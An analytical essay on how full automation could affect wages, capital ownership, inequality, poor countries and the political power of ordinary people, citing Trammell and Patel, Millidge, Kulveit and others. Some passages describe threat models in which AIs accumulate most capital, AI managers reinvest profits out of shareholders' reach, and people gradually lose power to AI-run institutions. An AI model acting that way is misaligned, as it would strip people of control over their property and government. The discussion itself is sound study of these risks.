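Employment figures have a similar weakness as a guide to full automation. In 1920, three years after Henry Ford began mass-producing tractors, American farms had nearly as many horses as ever. Current data come from a period when AI does some tasks and people do the rest, and in Korinek and Suh's simulations wages can hold up under those conditions until shortly before they collapse. Steady employment today is therefore little reassurance about AGI, just as a bad market for young programmers is little evidence that all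 work will go the same way. The price of AI time in jobs that AI can do from start to finish would be a better guide, because it limits what a person can earn in those jobs.

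## Income from owning the machines

People who can no longer earn a living might still live on what they own, as many retired people do now. Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model has wages halving every two years, expects most people to do well this way. In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that once machines do the work, the wealth of people who own real estate or machine-making businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and that even a small part of it should pay for a comfortable life. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) imagines trillions of software copies of human minds working for bare subsistence while biological humans live in retirement on their investments. The economist Bryan Caplan restates the idea in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, writing that people would earn wages as low as the machines' but would also own land, capital and robots.

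High returns would strengthen Hanson's argument, because people would need less capital to earn a given income. At a return of 5 percent, an income of $50,000 a year takes $1 million of capital. At 30 percent, it takes about $167,000. Small holdings could also grow into large ones. In the bottom half of American families, those with any stock typically held about $12,600 of it in 2022 (David Beren, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*, 2026). If such a family left its stock alone for ten years at a 30 percent return, it would have about $174,000, which could then pay $52,000 a year.

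But the family would need something else to live on for those ten years, and a family that started with nothing would still have nothing. Hanson warns that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that even a little capital would probably secure a comfortable retirement, but that people who own almost none might lead dreary lives or go hungry. Mechanize is a startup that Matthew Barnett co-founded to automate work, so it has a commercial interest in the hopeful part of that forecast.

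A high return on machines also does not let owners buy much more of everything. In Patel's conversation with Trammell and Imas, Trammell pointed out that robots could multiply quickly while each lost value. Suppose 100 robots become 130 in a year, but the price of a robot, measured in concert tickets, falls by 20 percent. The owner can then buy only 4 percent more tickets. The amount of machine-made goods that owners could buy would grow much faster than the amount of things like concerts or lakeside houses.

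### Who owns what today

The most debated account of how ownership would develop is Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The average gap between two people picked at random is twice the coefficient times the average amount. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If income averaged $100,000, the average gap would be $84,000, or $150,000 if everyone's income came from wealth.

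Ownership of stock is far more concentrated than wealth in general:

| American households, ranked by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock held by households, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

These shares give a Gini coefficient of 0.9 even if everyone within each group holds the same amount, so the true figure is probably higher. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent of households had no stock in 2022, even through a retirement account. In April 2026, Gallup found that the same share of adults owned no stock, according to the radio station KBEW 98 Country. Stock ownership is much less common in Britain, France, Germany and Canada than in the United States, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023).

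In the United States, the median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31 percent between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*. Income inequality fell slightly over the same period. The share of families that own stocks directly fell from 21 to 19 percent, while the typical direct holding rose 83 percent to $30,000, as Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*.

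The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost the worst kind of capital to own when automation arrives, because nobody can use it to make chips or robots, and the very rich won't want it either. They also doubt that the land under it would be worth much. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people. This is a good reason to expect homeowners to fall behind shareholders, but a house still shelters its owners and protects them from rising rents.

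### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

The essay's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow until a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts it. He reasoned that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, so their share of capital keeps rising. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when owners built more capital, most of the benefit went to workers.

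Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which owners receive 40 and workers 60. Let K be the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, both starting at 1. If the two are complements, output might be

Y = 100 / (0.4/K + 0.6/L)

and if machines can replace people completely, it might be

Y = 40K + 60L

The owners then save until they have two or four times as much capital, while the number of workers stays the same:

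| Capital | Complements: owners' income | Complements: workers' income | Substitutes: owners' income | Substitutes: workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 31 | 94 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 122 | 160 | 60 |

In the first case, the owners as a group have made themselves poorer. Each of them gained by saving more, but together they ended up with more machines for the same number of workers, which lowered the return on every machine and raised wages. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the only oases in a desert. If they all keep digging new ones, the price of water eventually falls by more than the supply has grown, and the benefit goes to the people who buy it.

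The evidence that capital and labor have been complements is strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that firmly supports this for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to its owners, as expected if the two are complements. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labor, which would make little sense if labor were not the scarce input. Piketty's main counterevidence was that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually tightly at the time, and that the pattern may disappear if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for depreciation.

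Full automation would move the economy to the second case. Full automation here means that capital is abundant and machines can make everything people want, or close to it. Workers could still earn a good wage, but after five doublings of capital in the example, owners would receive 1,280 units and workers 60. Less than 5 percent of income would then come from work, and nothing would push income back toward people who own little.

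### How differences in saving and returns compound

Once nearly all income comes from capital, a fortune's annual growth rate is its rate of return times the fraction of the return that its owner reinvests. The faster the economy grows, the sooner differences in saving lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two people each inherit $1 million, and one reinvests 90 percent of the return while the other reinvests half. After 20 years at a 5 percent return, the first is about one and a half times as rich as the second. At 30 percent, the first has $119 million and the second $16 million, more than a sevenfold difference.

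If everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, inequality would stop rising, but Trammell and Patel suggest the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising instead, partly because the rich have access to better investments. New companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

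Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Over a long enough time, most of it would belong to people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that wins 60 percent of the time and pays even money, the rule is to stake a fifth of one's wealth each time. People who stake much more eventually lose nearly everything, and those who stake much less grow their wealth more slowly.

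Great fortunes have always had these advantages, yet the heirs of the richest families of 1900 do not own most of the world's wealth. In Patel's conversation, Trammell explained that heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, even a careful heir could easily miss the few companies that produced most of the growth. Both causes may weaken, because AI could give every heir the same excellent advice, trusts can stop heirs from spending the capital, and people who live much longer need not pass their money on. Imas objected that rich people usually want admiration more than money for its own sake, which is why they have built libraries. Trammell replied that even if everyone else were generous, a few owners who never tired of accumulating would in time hold most of the capital.

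Young people would be particularly vulnerable. They now start with little, save from their wages and own something by the time they retire. Without wages, they would depend on what their parents gave them and when, and parents who lived to 150 might keep their capital for a very long time. Rugaber reports that the wealth gap between generations is already widening in the United States, where families headed by someone 75 or older are now the wealthiest and the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025.

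Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a milder version of the argument, in which good AI advice gives everyone the same return and the distribution of wealth freezes. Even that might not happen, because voters might tax the fortunes or the rich might have so many children that each inherits little. Large families used to break up fortunes, but this would be much less effective at high returns. A fortune that grows 30 percent a year for 30 years becomes about 2,600 times as large, so dividing it among four children would hardly matter.

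High returns could also help people who start with nothing but receive a basic income. If money grew 1,000-fold in a year, as Astral Codex Ten imagines for a very fast transition, someone who saved half of a $50,000 payment would have $25 million a year later. People born afterward would miss those returns, so the largest wealth gap might eventually be between them and people who were alive at the transition. This scenario depends on somebody paying the first $50,000 and on returns far above what most economists expect.

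### Poor countries without cheap labor to offer

Trammell and Patel also argue that poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones. Countries such as South Korea and China grew quickly by putting underused workers to work with foreign machines and methods. Low wages gave companies a good reason to bring those machines and methods in. A shirt factory with 100 workers saves $3.7 million a year by moving from a country where they earn $40,000 each to one where they earn $3,000. If robots make the shirts, the move saves nothing on wages, and the company could just as easily build near its customers or where electricity is cheap.

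Countries' incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital their people owned at the start. If one country has $300,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both grow at the same rate, the first will stay 30 times as rich. By the time both had grown 1,000-fold, the poorer country would have $10 million per person. But getting there would be much harder for the poorer country, because at a return of 30 percent its people would begin with $3,000 a year each and would have to spend most of that on food and shelter instead of reinvesting it.

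Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are already building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel think resources' share of income could stay low for a long time, although it would presumably approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually covered the Earth. A country that still owned a large, sunny desert might then become very rich.

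The argument is persuasive about investment attracted by cheap labor, but cheap labor never guaranteed that poor countries would catch up. Many African countries had plenty of it in the 1980s and still fell further behind. In Patel's conversation, Imas suggested that AI might let some countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany. If freely available AI models stay only months behind the best ones, poor countries could use them without owning the companies that make them. Trammell noted that even small savings would buy a lot if returns were high or machine-made goods became very cheap. He still urged poor countries to start buying into the AI supply chain now, since they own so little of it.

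### Would owners really receive everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise a great deal but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. Albrecht points out that people add capital only while it earns enough to cover the value it loses each year and the return savers want for waiting. Equipment loses value quickly when fast progress makes it obsolete. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value in a year and savers want a 3 percent return, another $100 of chips has to earn at least $33 a year. Capital can grow without limit only if additional chips keep earning that much, however many already exist. If returns fall below that threshold, for example because land is scarce, capital stops growing and its share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

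Workers could do well in that case, since a much smaller share of a far larger output can exceed what they earn now. The threshold is probably less of an obstacle than Albrecht suggests, though, because the progress that makes a chip obsolete also lets its owner buy a better one for the same money. A robot that could build a copy of itself within a year would earn about 100 percent, far above 33 percent. Albrecht is right that *Capital in the 22nd Century* moves quickly from easy substitution to an economy in which labor's share is zero. The length of the stage in between would depend mainly on land and energy, which neither side models in detail.

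Albrecht also disputes who would pay the worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. Suppose savers will invest only if they keep 5 percent after tax. With a 50 percent tax, a machine has to earn 10 percent, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned less. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages, while savers still keep their 5 percent. This matters much less once people no longer live on wages, and even before then a government could use the revenue to compensate workers. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, by more than a similar tax would today.

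Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, questions in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* whether people would need to own robots if robots could make everything for everyone. He also expects people to keep wanting art, entertainment and love from other people, and so to keep paying for human work. Thompson thinks it is inconsistent that Trammell and Patel assume people will still envy those who have more, but leave out the desire for human company.

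Demand for human work is a serious possibility, as Imas's experiments with art prints suggest, but it would support only people with something to sell that others want. Thompson's first point is weaker, because robots that could feed everyone would do so only if their owners sold the food or gave it away, and a person with no income cannot buy even a very cheap meal. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same reply to another defender of markets in *Dos Capital*, and adds that in so rich a world a very small tax would be enough to pay for everyone.

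Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he thinks several assumptions they leave unstated are unlikely to hold. These include that people will remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions among minds far more capable than their own, and have their property claims respected indefinitely, even claims to whole galaxies. He argues that if the law lets AIs own property, the ones that invest best will end up with nearly everything. Forbidding it would make it hard for AIs to trade and make contracts, so the economy would work less well. Thompson also finds it strange to imagine machines that can do anything but still obey the property law of 2025.

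Mowshowitz is less troubled by inequality among people. He would happily accept 1,000 times his present wealth and an end to aging even if someone else owned a galaxy. He worries that great wealth becomes political power, which could threaten everyone else's share.

### The comparison with landed aristocrats

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks people could lose their place as owners even if nobody broke the law. Millidge compares humanity to the landowning families who held most of the capital in Europe before industrialization. These families also controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the families seemed well placed to own the industrial economy. Within a century or two they had become a minor force in it, often without violence.

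He gives several reasons. Capital changed form, and people who owned good farmland did not necessarily know how to judge an investment in steam engines. Much of the growth came from new businesses that started with a small loan and expanded using their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. Landowners also charged newcomers less than the full value of the resources they supplied. Suppose a field with a waterfall is worth £50 a year to a farmer and £500 to a mill owner. A landlord who knows farming but not milling might think £80 an excellent rent, leaving the mill owner with the other £420. Investors might likewise undercharge AIs that understood a new industry much better than they did.

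Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose people own everything at first and lose 1 percent of their remaining share to AIs in each round of growth. After n rounds they own 0.99ⁿ of the total, which is half after about 69 rounds and a tenth after about 229. Their holdings can still grow throughout. If the economy doubles in each round, what people own grows by 98 percent instead of 100.

Millidge thinks the real losses would be much larger, since established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that new industries create. Suppose the economy grows by 30 percent a year, half of the new wealth from people's capital goes to AIs, and AIs keep all the gains on their own capital. People's holdings then grow by half each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, or 26 years, people would be 58 times as rich but would own less than 6 percent of an economy about 1,000 times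 as large.

Differences in spending could have the same effect without any further losses. If AIs owned 1 percent of all capital and reinvested all their returns at 30 percent a year, while people spent enough that their wealth grew by only 20 percent a year, the AIs would own half of all capital after about 57 years. By then, people's wealth would have grown more than 30,000-fold.

British landowners fit this pattern of gaining in absolute terms while receiving a smaller share of national income. By Crafts's figures, their share fell by more than half between 1770 and 1860, but the economy grew enough that their combined income still rose.

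Landowners also remained the richest group for longer than the comparison suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein, who studied the largest British fortunes, found that more than half of the very richest people were still landowners until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Some had profited from industry because they owned something the new economy needed, even when they had not chosen it for that reason. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family grew rich on rents from the parts of London built on its fields.

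British landowners' steepest decline began in the late 1870s. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, British wheat prices fell by about half in two decades, and farm rents fell by roughly a quarter. Parliament then taxed large inheritances, at a top rate of 8 percent in 1894 and 40 percent by 1919, and many families sold land after the First World War. David Cannadine's history of the British aristocracy, which dates the decline from around 1880, gives the loss of political power as much weight as the loss of income. Bad investing therefore explains only part of the decline, which was much faster once other people could outvote the landowners.

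Their descendants generally did not become poor. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced rare surnames through English inheritance records and found that families who were rich in the mid-nineteenth century were still wealthier than average several generations later. Millidge thinks that a minor rich person today, with modern medicine and a house in the country, probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago. If humanity's decline resembled theirs, most people with capital would become far richer but much less important.

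The people who overtook the landowners could legally own factories, whereas AIs today can't own anything. Any value from a new industry that investors fail to capture therefore goes to founders, managers, employees and customers, who are all human. This would increase inequality among people without reducing humanity's share. The comparison with the landowners would fully apply only if AIs could legally own property or gained control of companies that people own only in name.

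Investing broadly is also much easier than it was for a duke in 1780. Trammell told Patel that, leaving out the smallest American companies, private firms still account for well under 20 percent of total company value, and that AI may make it cheaper to sell shares to the public. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to do so before long, and Anthropic has since filed the paperwork. If most new companies eventually went public, an index fund would give people with savings a reasonable share of the growth.

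Owning shares, however, doesn't necessarily give people control over what a company does with its profits. Shareholders already know much less about a business than its managers do, and Millidge expects the gap to widen when AIs run companies at speeds and in industries that people can't follow. An AI manager might always have a good case for building another factory instead of paying a dividend. Its shareholders would look richer every year, but they could live on that wealth only if they could make the company pay them or find buyers for their shares.

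## Whether people without economic power would keep their share

Voters in democracies can insist that their governments protect property and pay pensions and benefits, but several writers doubt that they still could once nobody needed their work. The argument has three steps:

1. Governments and elites have provided for ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
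2. AGI could do the work, bring in the tax revenue and fight the wars.
3. Governments and elites would then provide less.

AGI could do these things almost by definition. The dispute is mostly about how much the need for people mattered in the past and what else might protect them.

### Why governments have provided for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became responsive largely because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. Countries also compete better if their workers can read, which gives even dictators a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested heavily in education, and democracy followed about two generations later. Dictators also depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

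The need for labor has not always led the powerful to treat people well. Feudal lords needed peasants and plantation owners needed slaves, but both groups got little more than subsistence. Industrialization changed this because educated and reasonably free workers produced far more than coerced ones, so governments could gain by investing in them.

Fear of revolt also mattered. Carvalho's account of why European elites conceded votes and welfare draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who stress that industry had brought together large numbers of workers who could organize. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on schooling, found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary education after civil wars, hoping to teach obedience. Governments also supported some people who were neither useful nor threatening. Britain's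 first state pensions were for people aged 70 and over, few of whom could still work or fight. The need for labor was probably one important cause among several.

### Who would hold power, and what people would lose

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments invest in schools, roads, courts and welfare because productive citizens pay more tax. Companies likewise offer good pay and perks when they must compete for staff. If AI gives a better return, Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to invest in AI instead. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody would profit from funding the schools. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, they call work most people's main bargaining chip and doubt that people who lost their work could count on a basic income. A government that taxed its AI companies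 to pay for a basic income might also fall behind competing countries that did not.

Laine made an earlier version of the argument under the pen name L Rudolf L, with less emphasis on poverty. If American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to the rest of the world, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take about 42 years. Laine worries more that society would stop changing. Money alone often fails to get results today, because talented people are scarce, hard to recognize and sometimes unwilling to sell their services. This gives outsiders with ability but little money a chance to succeed. With AGI, anyone rich enough could run thousands of copies of a brilliant AI, so those who were rich at the start might stay on top permanently.

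Carvalho emphasizes how classes depend on each other. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, as well as a steward and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to protect them in return. The owner of a robot workforce would need none of them. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm the family's land and run its household. The family no longer sells anything or hires anyone, so the government has no sales, profits or wages to tax.

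Carvalho offers this extreme example as part of a worst case. Few families could make their own computer chips and medicines, so most would still have to trade, and a government could tax land and factories instead of sales. But a family could lose its financial interest in its neighbors' health or education without becoming self-sufficient.

In all these accounts, some group of people stays in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that people as a whole could lose power, even if no AI rebelled and nobody planned it. Companies and governments that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that waited for human approval, until even executives and ministers were approving decisions they did not understand. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft the laws, interpret them and carry them out. Losses of power in one area would spread to others. For instance, companies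 that replaced their workers with AI would have more money to spend on influencing laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The remedy depends on whether the danger is a small elite, as in the other accounts, or competition itself, as in theirs. Spreading control of AI widely, as Drago and Laine propose, might be enough to prevent rule by a small elite, but it might not remove the competitive pressure, since millions of owners could each still feel pushed to hand over their decisions to AI.

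### The comparison with oil states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the claim that wealth from natural resources tends to harm a country's politics or economy. The government of a rentier state gets most of its income from such resources, usually oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens. Pumping oil takes few workers, and the government can sell the oil whether or not its people are healthy or educated. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

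Some versions of the comparison exaggerate how badly people in oil states live. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) contrasts Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money and most people stayed very poor.

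Norway did better than either. When companies found oil there in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, largely honest civil service. Its government has since saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth per citizen. But Norway differs from Equatorial Guinea in too many ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader made the same objection to a comparison of Norway and Congo. Norway's government also gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so it still depends heavily on people who work.

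The small Gulf monarchies are closer to an economy that does not need its citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Citizens get free schooling, free health care and well-paid government jobs. The foreign workers, without whom the economy would stop, have far fewer rights. This is nearly the opposite of what the argument predicts. However, there are so few citizens that sharing the oil money with them is cheap, and they cannot vote the ruling families out.

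Studies of many countries suggest that oil more reliably keeps autocrats in power than it makes their people poorer. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had become a democracy since 1960. A pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil reduced democracy. It seems to do so mainly by helping autocracies survive. Its effect on existing democracies is unclear, partly because so few of them have much oil.

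The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can tax people less and spend more on them, which weakens demands for a say in government. Ross cites a field experiment in Indonesia in which people watched officials more closely after a treatment based on taxation, but not after one based on windfall income. Another study he reviews found that autocracies with more non-tax income spent more on social programs, while democracies used such income to cut taxes on elites. These findings support the fear that people would lose influence, but not the prediction that autocrats would stop providing for them.

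Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil and autocracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries might have been autocratic anyway, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross let oil's effect differ after 1980, oil again appeared to hinder democracy.

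Better-governed countries may attract more drilling, which would hide some of the harm oil does. To deal with this, Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, based his estimates on sedimentary basins, the geological formations in which oil can form, because no government can change where they are. He found that oil makes countries less democratic, more corrupt and less able to collect taxes, but also richer per person, with no significant harm to the rest of the economy. The damage to democracy and tax collection occurred mostly in countries whose rulers had faced few checks between 1950 and 1965.

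Even this evidence is imperfect, because countries with weak checks on their rulers may have differed in other ways, and the basins are unusually common in countries with large Muslim populations. Adjusting for that reduces the estimated damage to institutions but does not eliminate it. The studies give more reason to worry about autocracies that become rich from AI than about long-established democracies.

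AI could also weaken people's position more than oil has. Oil states still need people to staff their armies, police forces and ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AGI could fill those jobs, and because it would not run out, states would not have that reason to develop other industries.

But oil money often goes straight to governments that own the wells, whereas AI profits go first to private companies, which governments have to tax. Ross cites research on five former Soviet republics which found that oil weakened government institutions only where the state dominated the industry. A government that depended on a few private AI companies for revenue could still listen to them instead of to voters, and Carvalho expects such companies to gain considerable power over what the government pays for.

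### What might protect people anyway

Rich countries already spend heavily on people whose work nobody needs. Public pensions alone cost them about 8 percent of output on average, and governments also support disabled people who have never been able to work. These programs are among the hardest to cut, which suggests that support does not depend mainly on usefulness. Carvalho himself says that advanced countries can neither afford nor dismantle their welfare states.

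Today's pensioners have allies in workers, whom the economy needs. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and they would be furious if the government abandoned their parents. If nobody worked, these allies would have no economic leverage. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and politicians would find a majority of jobless voters even harder to ignore. Pensions are therefore good evidence that people can keep a share without economic power as long as elections decide who governs, but much weaker evidence about whether elections would continue to do so.

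Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. If a government takes 80 percent of a surgeon's pay, she may retire early, leaving her patients worse off, but this can't happen if robots do the operations. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings, so they might be more willing to tax it. Mowshowitz argues that even a very small tax could support everyone in a rich enough economy.

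Owners could still move their capital abroad, and high returns would let them do it faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after nearly a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return.

Cheaper redistribution helps only if the people in power want to redistribute, or have to. A dictator who loses nothing by neglecting his subjects may not spend even 1 percent of output on them.

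Trammell and Patel also question whether power has to come from being useful. Rulers may have to listen to people who contribute nothing to production but can do serious damage. Trammell and Patel compare economic power to physical fitness, which people once got from their jobs and now get at the gym. Societies could likewise arrange for everyone to keep enough power to demand a say, but not enough to do catastrophic damage.

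Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers expanded welfare because rebel movements threatened to overthrow them in the 1960s and 1970s, and that similar threats explain why some other oil states are generous. Drago and Laine reply that rulers who make concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt nearly hopeless. There is already some evidence for the surveillance claim. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which then helped them suppress it.

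The reply is a strong argument against relying on revolt, because a crowd can do little against robot soldiers that never refuse an order. Giving everyone more destructive power would be dangerous, since some people would use it, and Trammell and Patel do not describe a safe version. It might be more practical to design military AI to refuse illegal orders, such as an order to keep a president in office after a lost election. This would replace the protection people have had from human soldiers' ability to refuse such orders.

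Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to Kulveit and colleagues. In their account, society moves toward disaster almost unopposed, and every reaction makes things worse. Jedlička expects people to organize against changes that harm them, perhaps well before AGI arrives. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

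The timing of such a reaction could matter a great deal, because workers who expect to lose their bargaining power still have it and can use it to demand protections that would be hard to repeal. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but says less about whether they would win. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate, but doubt that this would be enough, because companies that gained from automation could use their growing wealth to weaken the opposition.

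### Early signs to look for

The sources of tax revenue might change first. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil brings in about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a large shift from taxing workers to taxing AI companies as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. But that shift alone would show only that governments depended less on workers, not that they treated workers worse.

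Government benefits for people who cannot work would be a better test. If these benefits fell behind the cost of living while government revenue per person rose, that would be strong evidence for the argument. Benefits that kept pace with economic output even as labor taxes shrank would be strong evidence against it. Cuts made in 2026 are weak evidence either way, because most adults still work and governments still depend on their taxes.

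Education spending is harder to interpret. It could fall because there are fewer children or because AI tutors are cheap, and closing a course that trains people for a job that no longer exists doesn't necessarily harm anyone. It would be more worrying if poor children were learning less while the children of officials and business owners still got an excellent education.

Some small-scale evidence shows that government support can rise when demand for workers falls. After 1990, competition from Chinese imports destroyed factory jobs in parts of the United States. David Autor and two colleagues found that government payments to people in the worst-hit areas rose, mainly through existing programs such as disability insurance and public health care, but replaced only a small part of the lost earnings. The rest of the country was still working and paying taxes, however, so this does not show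 what would happen if demand for workers fell everywhere.

The earliest warning might come from autocracies that earn a lot from AI, since oil seems to have done most of its political damage where rulers faced few checks. Even there, benefits might not fall until years after people had lost the power to defend them, because rulers of oil states have often paid their citizens generously while giving them no say. Postponed elections, new limits on protest and the replacement of soldiers and police officers with machines could therefore be warning signs even while benefits are still rising.

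## Schemes for spreading the gains

As long as voters can make a government share the gains, they have to choose how. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that earns the income. The ranking runs from philanthropy, which gives them none, through a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund and universal basic capital, to machines that their owners can switch off. More control makes it harder for a future government to cut people off, but it also brings its own dangers.

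### From gifts to machines with an off switch

Philanthropy needs no law or tax office, and it can cross borders. Trammell and Ho imagine a stable version in which rich owners cooperate only with others who pay the rest of the population each year, so an owner who stopped giving would lose business partners. But the owners could agree at any time to give less, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this.

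A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It protects even people who have no savings and manage money badly, provided the law stops them from borrowing against future payments, as American law already does for Social Security. The usual objection, that people would work less, matters little once machines do the work. The main weakness is that people would own nothing and depend on a government able and willing to keep taxing the machines' owners. Some writers prefer universal basic services, in which the government provides things like food and housing directly. This protects people from rising rents but gives them less choice.

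A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Alaska's, which began with oil money, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Such a fund gives the government income and shareholder votes, but politicians can redirect the money. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half because of a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

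Universal basic capital gives each person investments of their own. A 2025 law created a small version in the United States, putting $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The account holds American stocks, and the child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18. By then the $1,000 would have grown to about $3,400 at a return of 7 percent a year, or $112,000 at 30 percent. A government would have to take away people's property to end such a scheme, which is harder than leaving a payment out of the next budget.

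People who own shares can sell them too soon. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and a small number of investors ended up controlling much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling their shares in an emergency.

Under Trammell and Ho's most extreme option, each citizen would own some valuable machines and a device for directing them, shutting them down or even destroying them. If a government or company stopped respecting people's rights, citizens could halt part of the economy, as workers can now by striking. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a badly designed version would be immensely risky. One angry owner could shut down a hospital's power supply, and a hacker might take over thousands of devices at once. The protection would also weaken if new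 machines came without these devices. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, the original machines would be only about 7 percent of the total.

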